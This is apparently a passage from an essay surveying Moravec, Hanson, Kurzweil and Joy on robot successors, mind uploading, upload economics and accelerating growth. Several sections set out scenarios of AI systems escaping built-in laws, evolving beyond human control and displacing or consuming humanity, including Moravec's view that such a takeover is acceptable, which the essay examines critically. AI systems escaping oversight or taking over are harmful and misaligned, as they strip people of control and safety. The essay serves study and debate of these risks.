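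Drexler's plan for AI systems to restrain one another needed the systems to be similar in strength, and Moravec's anti-trust clauses are meant to keep them that way. A lawful company's own motives would lead it to split up when it got too big. If an outlaw company didn't split, the others would have to catch it while they were still a match for it. Whether they could depends on how fast one company can pull ahead, so an early catch is more plausible with Moravec's slow, shared growth than with a sudden local takeoff.

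Platt said that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Another weakness in *The Age of Robots* is that companies could sway the voters who elect the governments that write the companies' laws. In Moravec's account, companies compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company could use the same methods to make voters want a lower company tax without breaking any rule. Built-in law could forbid political persuasion, but somebody would have to distinguish it from advertising, and the companies would find loopholes more easily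 than voters could close them.

### Beyond the reach of the law

Company law wouldn't bind people who wanted to become superintelligent themselves, so Moravec proposed separate rules for them. People on Earth could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom there.

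Companies would move into space too, to escape high taxes on dangerous facilities and to do large-scale research. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and build itself into a laboratory of almost any size. If the parent company on Earth then failed, the laboratory would keep operating without an owner. Moravec used the name "Exes" for both these orphaned laboratories and the former humans.

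Exes would continually redesign themselves and specialise, some holding territory near the Sun and others heading for the stars. Moravec compares them to the creatures in pond water under a microscope, though some would be as large as planets. Some would be parasites that began as parts of larger beings. He expected trade, compromise and merger to settle most conflicts because, as he told Platt, fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces".

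This society has no government, and Moravec relies partly on reputation to hold it together. A person can keep track of about two hundred relationships, but an Ex could remember billions of others indefinitely, so a cheat would soon run short of partners. He also expected each Ex to protect its character by keeping a constitution, a set of basic principles that it would hardly ever alter, while it rebuilt the rest of itself as often as it liked. Exes with useful constitutions would prosper and spread, those with bad ones would disappear, and the constitutions would evolve over long periods.

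None of this gives much protection to the people on Earth. Moravec says the built-in laws will "diminish in significance" as orphaned divisions alter themselves far from human voters. He also says the space frontier will develop faster than Earth's tame economy, and that any entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", with its matter, energy and useful thoughts put to someone else's purposes. He expects this to happen routinely to people who stay on Earth too long before becoming Exes. The pensioners never leave, and their planet holds more than 2,000 times as much matter as the asteroid belt.

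Moravec suggests a few defences. Police clauses could extend to guarding the planet, and lawful companies would have divisions in space with the same sunlight and raw materials as the Exes. But those divisions would also have to pay taxes, please customers on Earth and obey laws. If the Exes grow faster without these burdens, the defenders will fall behind.

Reputation may not protect humans much either. It gives an Ex a reason to deal fairly with anyone whose business or good opinion it needs, but retired humans would have little to offer a being the size of a planet. Exes might still value decency for its own sake, since Moravec expected former companies to keep much of their old law and former humans to stay humanly decent. Under the selection he describes, however, a constitution that spares Earth could last only as long as sparing Earth puts Exes at little disadvantage.

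When Platt asked about this stage, Moravec said he didn't think humanity would last long, though the takeover would be "swift and painless". People lose the planet through competition among many machines, none of which has outgrown the rest or planned to rule. Bostrom later listed such competition among the dangers of a world without a singleton. To prevent this outcome, people could shut down every space laboratory whose parent company fails and stop anyone from becoming an Ex. But an authority able to enforce those rules indefinitely, on thousands of asteroids and against minds that are getting smarter, would be close to a singleton itself.

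### Children of our minds

Moravec didn't regard this outcome as a defeat. In *The Universal Robot*, he argues that humans have two kinds of heredity, a biological kind passed on through DNA and a cultural kind passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. The cultural part already holds far more information, changes much faster, and keeps taking over jobs that biology used to do. With fully intelligent robots, it can exist without a human body. Robots that learn our skills, share our goals and take their values from us are therefore "the children of our minds", and parents expect their children to outlive and surpass them.

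Moravec told Platt that such successors would not mean our extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He also argued that sooner or later biological humans will face an ice age, a comet or an incurable disease they can't handle, and that beings able to remake themselves could survive it. He expected future minds to recreate past people in simulation, out of interest in their own origins. Penrose called this a total misconception, saying that no increase in computing power would let anyone calculate the past in such detail.

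The comparison with children depends on the successors sharing our goals. The first robots, which people would design and train, may share them. Their descendants are much less certain to do so after a long period among the Exes, where the laws have weakened and competition determines which principles survive. The information that descends from us might be very large but include almost nothing that anyone now cares about. Moravec can reply that human values have also drifted over the centuries and few people regard their descendants as strangers because of it, although those descendants didn't treat their living ancestors as raw material.

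Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He explained why in an interview with Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He refused to argue about whether the machines the book described were possible, because he thought that debate only encouraged people to build them. He objected to seeing people as nothing more than information-processing machines. He accepted that the comparison is useful in science, but thought that those who take it for the whole truth lose their reverence for human beings and then find the end of humanity bearable. He said that the Nazis' metaphor of Jews as vermin had helped make murder possible.

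The parallel is unfair in one important way, because Moravec wanted to give every living person a generous income and a choice, and he singled out no group for harm. But Weizenbaum's narrower point, that this way of thinking makes humanity's end seem acceptable, fits what Moravec told Platt about a swift and painless takeover. Moravec's answer on consent was also weak. He expected people to choose each new robot freely in the market, and he compared his own influence to that of a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder. He said that people who disliked where this was heading would "get used to it".

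### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec described an operation for people who didn't want to stay behind, performed while the patient is awake. A robot surgeon places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. It scans the top few millimetres, writes a program that simulates that layer, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly. In the *Mind Children* version, the patient also has a button that switches between the tissue and the simulation, and tests it until they notice no difference. The program then takes over permanently, and the surgeon removes the dead layer. The surgeon repeats the process a little deeper each time until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

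Penrose found this horrific, and doubted that the button would prove anything. A patient might well not notice the loss of a small piece of brain. With each further piece lost, there would be less of the person left to notice, so awareness could fade completely while the computer went on giving the right responses.

Penrose's wider complaint was that Moravec treated a disputed theory of mind as settled. He described three positions. According to strong AI, thinking is computation, and any machine that performs the right computation is conscious. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could imitate everything the brain does and still experience nothing. If so, "insentient robots" would take over the planet in Moravec's future. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought uses physical processes no computer can imitate, so computers would never achieve real understanding and people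 would stay in charge. He conceded that if strong AI were true, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one".

Moravec answered Penrose's position with a test. In *Rise of the Robots*, he writes that if brains have some ability that computers lack, robots will still lack particular human or animal skills even after they have enough computing power. He saw no evidence of such an ability. The moderator of an internet discussion group on nanotechnology had made much the same point in January 1990, that Penrose is wrong if engineers can build smart machines. Replying in that discussion, Lovejoy (1990) pointed out in *Re* that such a test can show how a machine behaves but not whether it is conscious.

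That doesn't refute Searle, who had imagined a person following written rules to produce intelligent replies in Chinese without understanding a word. In a 1999 letter about the review "Hello, HAL", Moravec replied that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of such conversation. Nobody can picture a process on that scale, which is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the example. But Moravec's reply doesn't show that the process would be conscious, so someone who had the operation would still be taking a risk.

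Even after a successful transfer, the patient would be at a disadvantage, because the surgeon is already a highly capable robot and other machines have had time to get ahead. Moravec gives the transferred mind a speed control, which the patient turns up to 10,000 times the old rate. Boredom then interferes with work on long problems, so the patient reduces it, and after that needs more memory. Soon old friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines than like the human they knew. Among the Exes, anyone who stopped making such changes would risk being slower than the others.

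## Hanson's economy of copied brains, 1994–2001

Moravec's patient moves into a machine after robots have already overtaken people. Hanson asked what would happen if the copied people came first. As he recalled in a 2006 exchange between Hanson and Hughes, he wrote "If Uploads Come First" over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school in economics. People who speculated about the future seemed to him to know more physics and biology than social science, so he took one technology, the computer model of a particular person's brain, and applied simple economics to it. He called such a model an upload. (Brain emulation is now the more common term.)

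### One lawyer, many copies

Engineers could make an upload without knowing how the brain as a whole works, as long as they could model its cells or synapses and record how one person's are connected. Hanson expected most early uploads to go mad because of errors in modeling details such as hormones. But a good copy, even with only crude eyes and fingers, could write novels or do mathematics for money.

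The economic effect of copying brains depends on whether human-level AI comes first. Someone with loyal human-level AIs would be like the owner of a hundred slaves, each as skilled as the owner, and would have hardly any reason to work. Without such AI, human minds remain scarce in production, and anyone who can make more of them can earn a lot.

Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her house, spouse or job, but it would already know contract law. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its own computer. Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that hardware, power and loan repayments cost a copy $10,000, and that she would find life worthwhile on another $5,000. Everyone involved gains from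 the first copy and from the next. Copying stays profitable until there are so many lawyers that the wage has dropped to about $15,000. By then most lawyers who wanted more have left the profession, and a large fraction of those remaining are copies of her.

Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, wages would still fall, as long as the few who agreed couldn't conspire to keep wages up. If no upload knew a trade, copies could borrow money to learn it. But jobs that need a good body would be safer for a while, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million copies of one person may also have few new ideas, which would be a handicap in creative work but not much of one in contract law.

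Ordinary populations can't grow this fast because each child takes many years to raise and train. This was true even of the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. Uploads are already trained when they are copied, so their number can grow as fast as factories can build computers and lenders will finance them. Total wealth grows more slowly than the number of uploads, so wealth per upload falls.

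Few people today would work for subsistence wages, and Hanson accepted that if values stayed the same, refusals would eventually stop wages falling. But he expected selection to change those values. Lenders would look for capable people with unusual preferences, who would be the most likely to repay, and the workforce would soon consist mostly of copies of whoever would work for the least. Attitudes to death would shift in the same way. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture, knowing that the copy would probably run out of money and lose its computer. People who compared this to forgetting a party after drinking too much would leave more copies than people who considered it dying.

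In the long run, selection favours those who get the highest return on their money, including money they spend on leisure that keeps them productive. It doesn't favour poverty or copying for its own sake. A family of copies that multiplies just because it enjoys company becomes numerous for a while, then loses out to families that invest better. Pleasures that don't pay for themselves disappear, and children mostly disappear too, because an adult copy is much cheaper.

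### Taxes, bans and a dollar a year

Wages can fall while the world gets richer, because much of what the uploads produce goes to the people who lent them money or who own land, factories and computers. Hanson argued that an ordinary person with a reasonable mix of these assets would gain more from them than they lost in wages, and could stop working and keep getting richer. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for shares.

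He knew that many people wouldn't do this and would later ask politicians to rescue them. In that case he preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to the losers, to a ban. A ban in one country would move the work to another, and even a world government might miss copies hidden behind encryption. Meanwhile computers would go on improving. When uploads finally arrived, they would be cheaper and faster, so the change would be more sudden. (He noted that a tax on copies would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if one counted each copy as a person.)

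The 2006 exchange began because Hughes had called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted a basic income, limits on working hours and, if necessary, limits on copying. He also thought that Hanson, by leaving out most regulation, had slipped in a political programme without saying so. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, and that he was not a libertarian. He then asked who the poor would be. A copy might live on a dollar a year but belong to the most numerous family on Earth, while a human with a hundred times that income might starve, because humans cost much more to keep alive. Hughes replied that he wanted a roughly equal society whatever the answer, though he admitted he found the question troubling.

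Hanson's best argument was that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers would have to pay lawful staff $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or work out how many people each product must have needed, and every country would have to take part. Hanson and Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. In his closing remarks, Hughes pointed to Bostrom's singleton as a better starting point than either a ban or free competition. Raising wages much in Hanson's world would therefore take a far stronger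 central authority than any he had included in it.

They also disagreed about whether the outcome was bad, a question economics can't settle. Hughes called it a version of the runaway-AI danger, with "individual viral egos instead of one monolithic AI". He held that people who don't exist yet have no right to be created. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, so he saw a large moral loss in a wage floor that kept billions of uploads from existing.

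### A few dozen people

In 1994 Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to short people rising up one night to kill the tall. Short people could do it if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be killed next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that lead separate lives, such as neighbouring nations, or masters and slaves. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He warned against banishing them to space, owning them as property or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits how far his own remedy for the losers could go. He applied the same argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt in a footnote.

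Integration would be difficult, partly because uploads could be much smaller and faster than humans. Using Drexler's designs for tiny computers, Hanson calculated that an upload could have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall and live about 260 times faster than we do. If a human took a minute to answer its question, the upload would experience a wait of more than four hours. He expected fast uploads to form communities that ran at a common speed, because this would be more economical. These communities would be separate from human society, and he thought that kind of separation made violence more likely.

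His argument is also weaker if the workforce descends from fewer people. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload, or if hardware is cheap enough to run even the first uploads very fast, the first few uploads will have a long lead in experience and a proven record. Hanson thought billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every job. He saw this as a problem of fairness and a reason to develop the technology sooner, while computers were still expensive.

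Copying also creates a problem of power. People now belong to many overlapping groups, which makes it hard for one group, such as the short, to plot against another. But if ten billion workers were copies of forty people, each original would have 250 million copies, all starting with the same memories and habits. They would diverge with experience, and Hanson expected some families of copies to fight among themselves constantly, others to be very loyal, and some to centralise decisions about copying to keep up the price of their labour. A loyal family of that size would have some of the advantages of a single agent, although its members might own little, since lenders could hold most of the capital. Hanson's many-actor world might therefore have far fewer independent actors than workers.

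### From 4 per cent growth to 45

The 1994 essay contains no equations. Hanson supplied them in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he drafted in 1998 and later economists date to 2001. He took a standard model of economic growth and added machines that can replace workers. World output, Y, depends on general technology (A), labour (L), ordinary computers (M) and all other capital (K):

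Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. One per cent more labour, for instance, raises output by a quarter of a per cent. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs multiplies output by only 1.7. One can think of the missing 0.23 as land and other things that nobody can make more of. Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, that general technology improves by 1 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Growth before and after machines replace workers then follows in four steps:

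1. Before the change, better technology adds 1 percentage point a year, population growth adds 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.4, and cheaper computers add 0.02 × 35, or about 0.7. The total is 2.07 points.
2. People invest part of the extra output in more capital and computers, which produce more output in turn. The exponents on the things output can buy add up to 0.52, so the initial push is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 2.08. The result is growth of 4.3 per cent a year, and the economy doubles in 16 years.
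3. Once a machine can do a worker's job for less than the wage, labour becomes something to manufacture. Its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02, and human population growth stops mattering. Cheaper computers now add 0.27 × 35, or about 9.4 points. With technology's 1 point, the push is 10.4.
4. Output can now buy workers as well as tools, so the exponents on things it can buy add up to 0.77. The multiplier rises to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.77), or 4.35, and growth reaches 45 per cent a year. The economy doubles in about 18 months.

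(These are continuous rates. Compounded over a full year, 45 per cent comes to 57.)

Human wages then follow the price of the machines that can replace people, so they halve every two years. The number of machine workers grows by about 80 per cent a year, nearly twice as fast as output, so each machine worker has less and less to live on. A woman who earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments, and who reinvests enough to keep the same share of the world's capital, would after six years earn $6,250 in wages and about $75,000 from investments. A neighbour with the same wage but no investments would have only the $6,250. Hughes had people without investments in mind when he asked Hanson to see the world as the billions living on a few dollars a day would.

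A small change to the assumptions reverses the forecast for wages. Some customers may want a human waiter or nurse, perhaps for status. If such jobs keep 0.05 of labour's original 0.25 share of output, growth slows only to 31 per cent a year and the economy doubles in 27 months. Human wages initially drop to a fifth of their old share of output, but then rise with the economy by almost 30 per cent a year.

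The growth forecast depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices stopped falling when machines replaced workers, the same equation would give growth of 4.3 per cent, no faster than before. If they halved every four years instead of every two, it would give about 25 per cent.

Hanson regarded his numbers as conservative because technology in the main model improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. In a variant where technology improves with experience of production, giving machines less than 4 per cent of labour's role shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and giving them slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. The variant shows how dramatic the effect could be, but it is a poor guide to what would actually happen because such a small change in one assumption alters its results so much.

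He also considered gradual automation, in which humans have a different advantage over computers in each job and machines first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Each machine makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The later part of the change could still be quick. If the human advantage in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale is three times that in a job a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. This assumes the same fall in computer prices, and output per person growing by 22 per cent a year.

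### Do wages have to fall?

Later economists have supported Hanson more on growth than on wages. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that machines able to do all productive work would greatly speed up growth in almost any standard model, and that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. Wages can still rise, though, if total income grows fast enough. They compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their original level once firms have built enough offices and equipment for everybody. If their skills differ even slightly, natives as a group gain from the exchange.

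Trammell and Korinek describe two ways this can go wrong. First, robots may get cheaper so fast that investors buy them instead of tools for human workers. In one of their models, wages fall if general technology improves more slowly than the growth rate of robot productivity multiplied by equipment's share of output. Hanson's figures were 35 per cent a year for robot productivity growth and one half for equipment's share, so general technology would have to improve by more than 17 per cent a year to keep wages from falling. He assumed 1 per cent. Second, people and robots may have to share a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 per cent of the economy today, far below the 23 per cent missing from Hanson's exponents. But even a small fixed share can hold wages down if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technical progress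 improves only the machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result. He argues that in the long run people earn the value of the computing power needed to replicate their work, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, but total wages are higher than they were before AI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as much as they used to. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as their old ones.

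The argument assumes that the workers who leave can take everything they need with them. Restrepo says it fails if AI uses a finite resource that human workers also need, or if there are diminishing returns. Hanson's model includes diminishing returns. A community that wanted to farm as before would need fields and fuel, and billions of uploads might already have bid up the price of both.

Uploads are also a harder case than most AI for hopeful results about wages, which tend to need people to differ from machines in some way that customers will pay for. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as possible examples, and add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not dwindled to nothing, even though engines have replaced them for most work. But an upload of a good nurse has her patience and sense of humour, so patients could prefer the nurse only because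 she has a human body or because they know she is human. That preference is a matter of taste, and none of these models can predict whether it is strong enough to support human wages.

### A sequence of growth modes

An economy that doubles every 18 months sounds absurd, so Hanson looked for precedents. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised several times, he modelled two million years of world output as a few periods, or modes, of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. A new mode begins as a small sector within the old economy. For example, a sector that doubles every year might start as a thousandth of an economy that otherwise doubles every 15 years. It would be barely noticeable in the totals for most of a decade, but after about 11 years it would be as large as everything else combined, and from then on the whole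 economy would grow at nearly its pace.

Hanson tried two ways of joining the modes. The first simply adds them together. The second, which he preferred, lets each change be sharp or gradual, depending on whether the new way of life competes with the old one or helps it. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so that change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, so that one was slow. The second method gives these figures in the version of May 2000:

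| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the last column, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson illustrated this with a scenario in which the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He didn't claim to know when the change would come, and his methods gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

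Hanson's forecast doubling time kept getting shorter. In June 1998, announcing his first results in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In March 2000 he announced a revision under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. The May 2000 text gives a doubling time of weeks, and the abstract of a later version gives one measured in days. The early range is close to what he got by adding the modes, which puts the next doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years. Both methods fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so the historical data give little reason to prefer either.

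Hanson reported a test that counted against the second method, which he preferred. Using only data up to 1900, simple addition predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the second method predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The second method also implies that industry's real doubling time is 6.3 years and that the world had not yet reached it. On those figures, output should have been doubling about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

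The ancient data are worse than the small errors suggest. Hanson had 54 data points, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived early output from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two population estimates. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the later estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used. As far as he could tell, the figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson's series uses the same figures for those years, which cover most of the farming mode.

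Garfinkel mainly criticized a different theory, that growth has sped up smoothly as the economy got bigger. In the discussion of his post, he called Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative, but he thought it more likely that growth before industry was irregular, with some upper limit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration, pointing out that a model with more adjustable numbers will fit better and that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of the kind of historical guesswork Garfinkel distrusted.

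In the smooth model with random shocks that Roodman fitted, world output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. He doesn't take this literally, because infinite output would violate the laws of physics. A similar formula from 1960 predicted an infinite human population on 13 November 2026. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse. He also observed that Hanson's growth modes imply something similar. If the economy doubles every few days in the next mode, the mode after that could begin within days and double the economy in seconds.

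The past therefore gives some reason to expect another acceleration, but almost none to expect the economy to double in weeks rather than years. It also doesn't show who would benefit first. Each growth mode in Hanson's scheme starts in a small sector, which could be spread across the world or belong to one firm. If output doubled every two weeks, a firm that kept the new methods to itself would be four times as large as an otherwise equal rival that started a month later. Hanson expected the methods to spread, and he defended this view against Yudkowsky in 2008.

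## Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, 1999–2005

Kurzweil saw one continuous acceleration from the first living cells to the computer, which he called the law of accelerating returns. Hanson instead divided the history of growth into a few steady periods with sudden changes between them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described people joining their minds to ever more capable machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives the fullest version of his argument. His "Singularity" is a period of technical change so fast that it seems to split human history in two, though the rate of growth stays finite.

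### From price curves to dates

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, evolution speeds up because each stage supplies tools for the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and built them by hand, but later engineers used existing computers to design new ones. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

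In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) explains that any single method of computing eventually reaches a limit. Manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum, and then transistors took over. He counts five such methods, from electromechanical calculators to the integrated circuit, and expects three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. In a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he said that his chart of computing power per dollar began with the 1890 census, and that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression was visible on it.

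Kurzweil also claimed that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. A smoothly rising rate gives about 15,000.) His evidence was fifteen lists of key events in the history of life and technology, which together show the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. But the lists were all made recently, and people remember recent events in more detail. A historian in 1500 might well have produced a list that sped up towards 1500. Kurzweil's predicted dates depend mainly on computer prices, which don't have this problem.

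To estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain, Kurzweil used Moravec's retina-based figure of 10^14 calculations per second and two other estimates. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had simulated the brain regions that locate a sound by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Their simulation took 10^11 calculations per second, and those regions contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which also suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took 10^8 calculations per second, and scaling up to 100 billion neurons gives 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious. A copy of one particular person would need about 10^19, because it would have to model individual connections. All three estimates start from regions that deal with sight, sound or movement, so Penrose's objection to Moravec, that too little was known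 about the rest of the brain, applies to all of them.

A personal computer in 2005 performed about 10^9 calculations per second. The price curve would bring $1,000 worth of computing to 10^16 per second by 2025, and Kurzweil brought the date forward to about 2020 by assuming specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. He allowed roughly another decade for software, and expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, the date he had given in 1999.

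The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier complained that Kurzweil assumed the software would appear. Kurzweil replied that his plan was to scan the brain, work out how each region operates, and copy the methods. He argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes, excluding repetition. The genome's small size is encouraging, but a living cell already has the machinery to follow the genome's instructions, and an adult brain also contains decades of learning. Kurzweil himself estimated that programmers' productivity doubles only every six years.

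For the Singularity, Kurzweil compared the computing power the world would buy in a year with the power of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each come to 10^26 calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing in a year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computing power bought in that year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
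| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times greater |

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he thought machine intelligence a billion times greater than human intelligence would change human life profoundly, while machine intelligence that only equaled it would not. The date depends little on his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Kurzweil calculated that the Singularity would come about eight years later if the estimate were a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it were a billion times too low.

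Growth has to keep accelerating, however. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, and in the table they happen in about 13 years, or one every five months. If computing power per dollar doubled once a year from 2032, roughly the pace Kurzweil reported in 2005, it would reach 10^26 in 2062. The comparison also treats calculation as if it were intelligence, but a billion times as much calculation might produce far less than a billion times as much insight.

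### How people would merge with machines

Surgeons already implant electronics that restore some hearing to deaf people or treat Parkinson's disease. Kurzweil expected later devices to need no surgery. Billions of nanorobots, each no bigger than a blood cell, would travel through the brain's capillaries, at first to scan the brain. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the robots could record its connections and activity from close by and send the data wirelessly to computers.

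The main obstacle is the blood-brain barrier, a tightly packed lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A robot small enough to slip through would be too small to do much. Kurzweil therefore suggested that a larger robot might stay in the blood vessel and push a very thin arm through the lining, or scan the neurons from inside the vessel.

The robots would later send signals as well as record them. They would create virtual reality by blocking signals from the eyes, ears and skin and substituting signals from an artificial scene. They would also aid thinking by adding to the brain's connections, which number about a hundred trillion. In his 2001 talk, Kurzweil imagined multiplying that number by a million, which would let people recognise more patterns, think faster and download knowledge.

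In Kurzweil's forecast, the biological part of the mind stays about the same size while the machine part at least doubles every year. Suppose a man's implants initially do one per cent as much thinking as his brain. After seven years of doubling they do more than his brain does, and after twenty they do about 10,000 times as much. There is no single moment at which a machine replaces him, and he may feel like the same person throughout.

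Kurzweil inferred from this that there would be no separate "they" to take over. The machines would use methods copied from human brains, learn from human culture, and work inside human bodies. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he wrote. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview he said that AI was "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars".

But a machine can be "human" in very different ways. The man with the implants is still living the life he had before them, with its memories and attachments. A program in a data centre may use a method that engineers found in his visual cortex, but it isn't him, and its goals may differ from his. Kurzweil's book contains both kinds of being. In its imaginary conversations, a machine called George, speaking from 2048, explains that machines design their own next generation rather quickly. Asked about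 machine knowledge as distinct from human knowledge, he replies, "We like to think of it as one civilization." An intelligence explosion could therefore start in machines separate from any person, even if many people also had implants.

Kurzweil expected people who refused enhancement to see the machines as devoted servants, though serving them would take only a trivial part of the machines' thinking. Molly, a woman from 2004 in the same conversations, says this would make her a "revered pet". Kurzweil, who appears as himself, compares keeping her biological to preserving the rain forest, and Molly implies that people are doing that badly.

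### Joy's warning about self-replication

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, describes how an early partial copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* alarmed him. Kurzweil gave it to him in 1998, when they met in a hotel bar where Kurzweil and Searle were arguing about whether robots could be conscious.

The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy learned who had written it only on the next page. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better. Society would eventually become too complex for humans to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide, so the machines would be in control without having seized power. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control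 of the machines and have no further use for everybody else. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy found more to worry about in Moravec's book *Robot*, which compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined North and South America, slightly more efficient mammals from the north wiped out almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy then reread *Engines of Creation* and was struck by how naive some of Drexler's safeguards seemed.

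Joy thought Kurzweil's robots, Drexler's assemblers and engineered organisms were all dangerous because they could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, and nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities. But a small group with the right knowledge might be able to release a replicator. Joy worried more about accidents and the thousands of people who might misuse these technologies than about one machine with a plan. He also did not think merging with machines offered an escape, because a person downloaded into a robot would probably no longer be human in any sense we understand.

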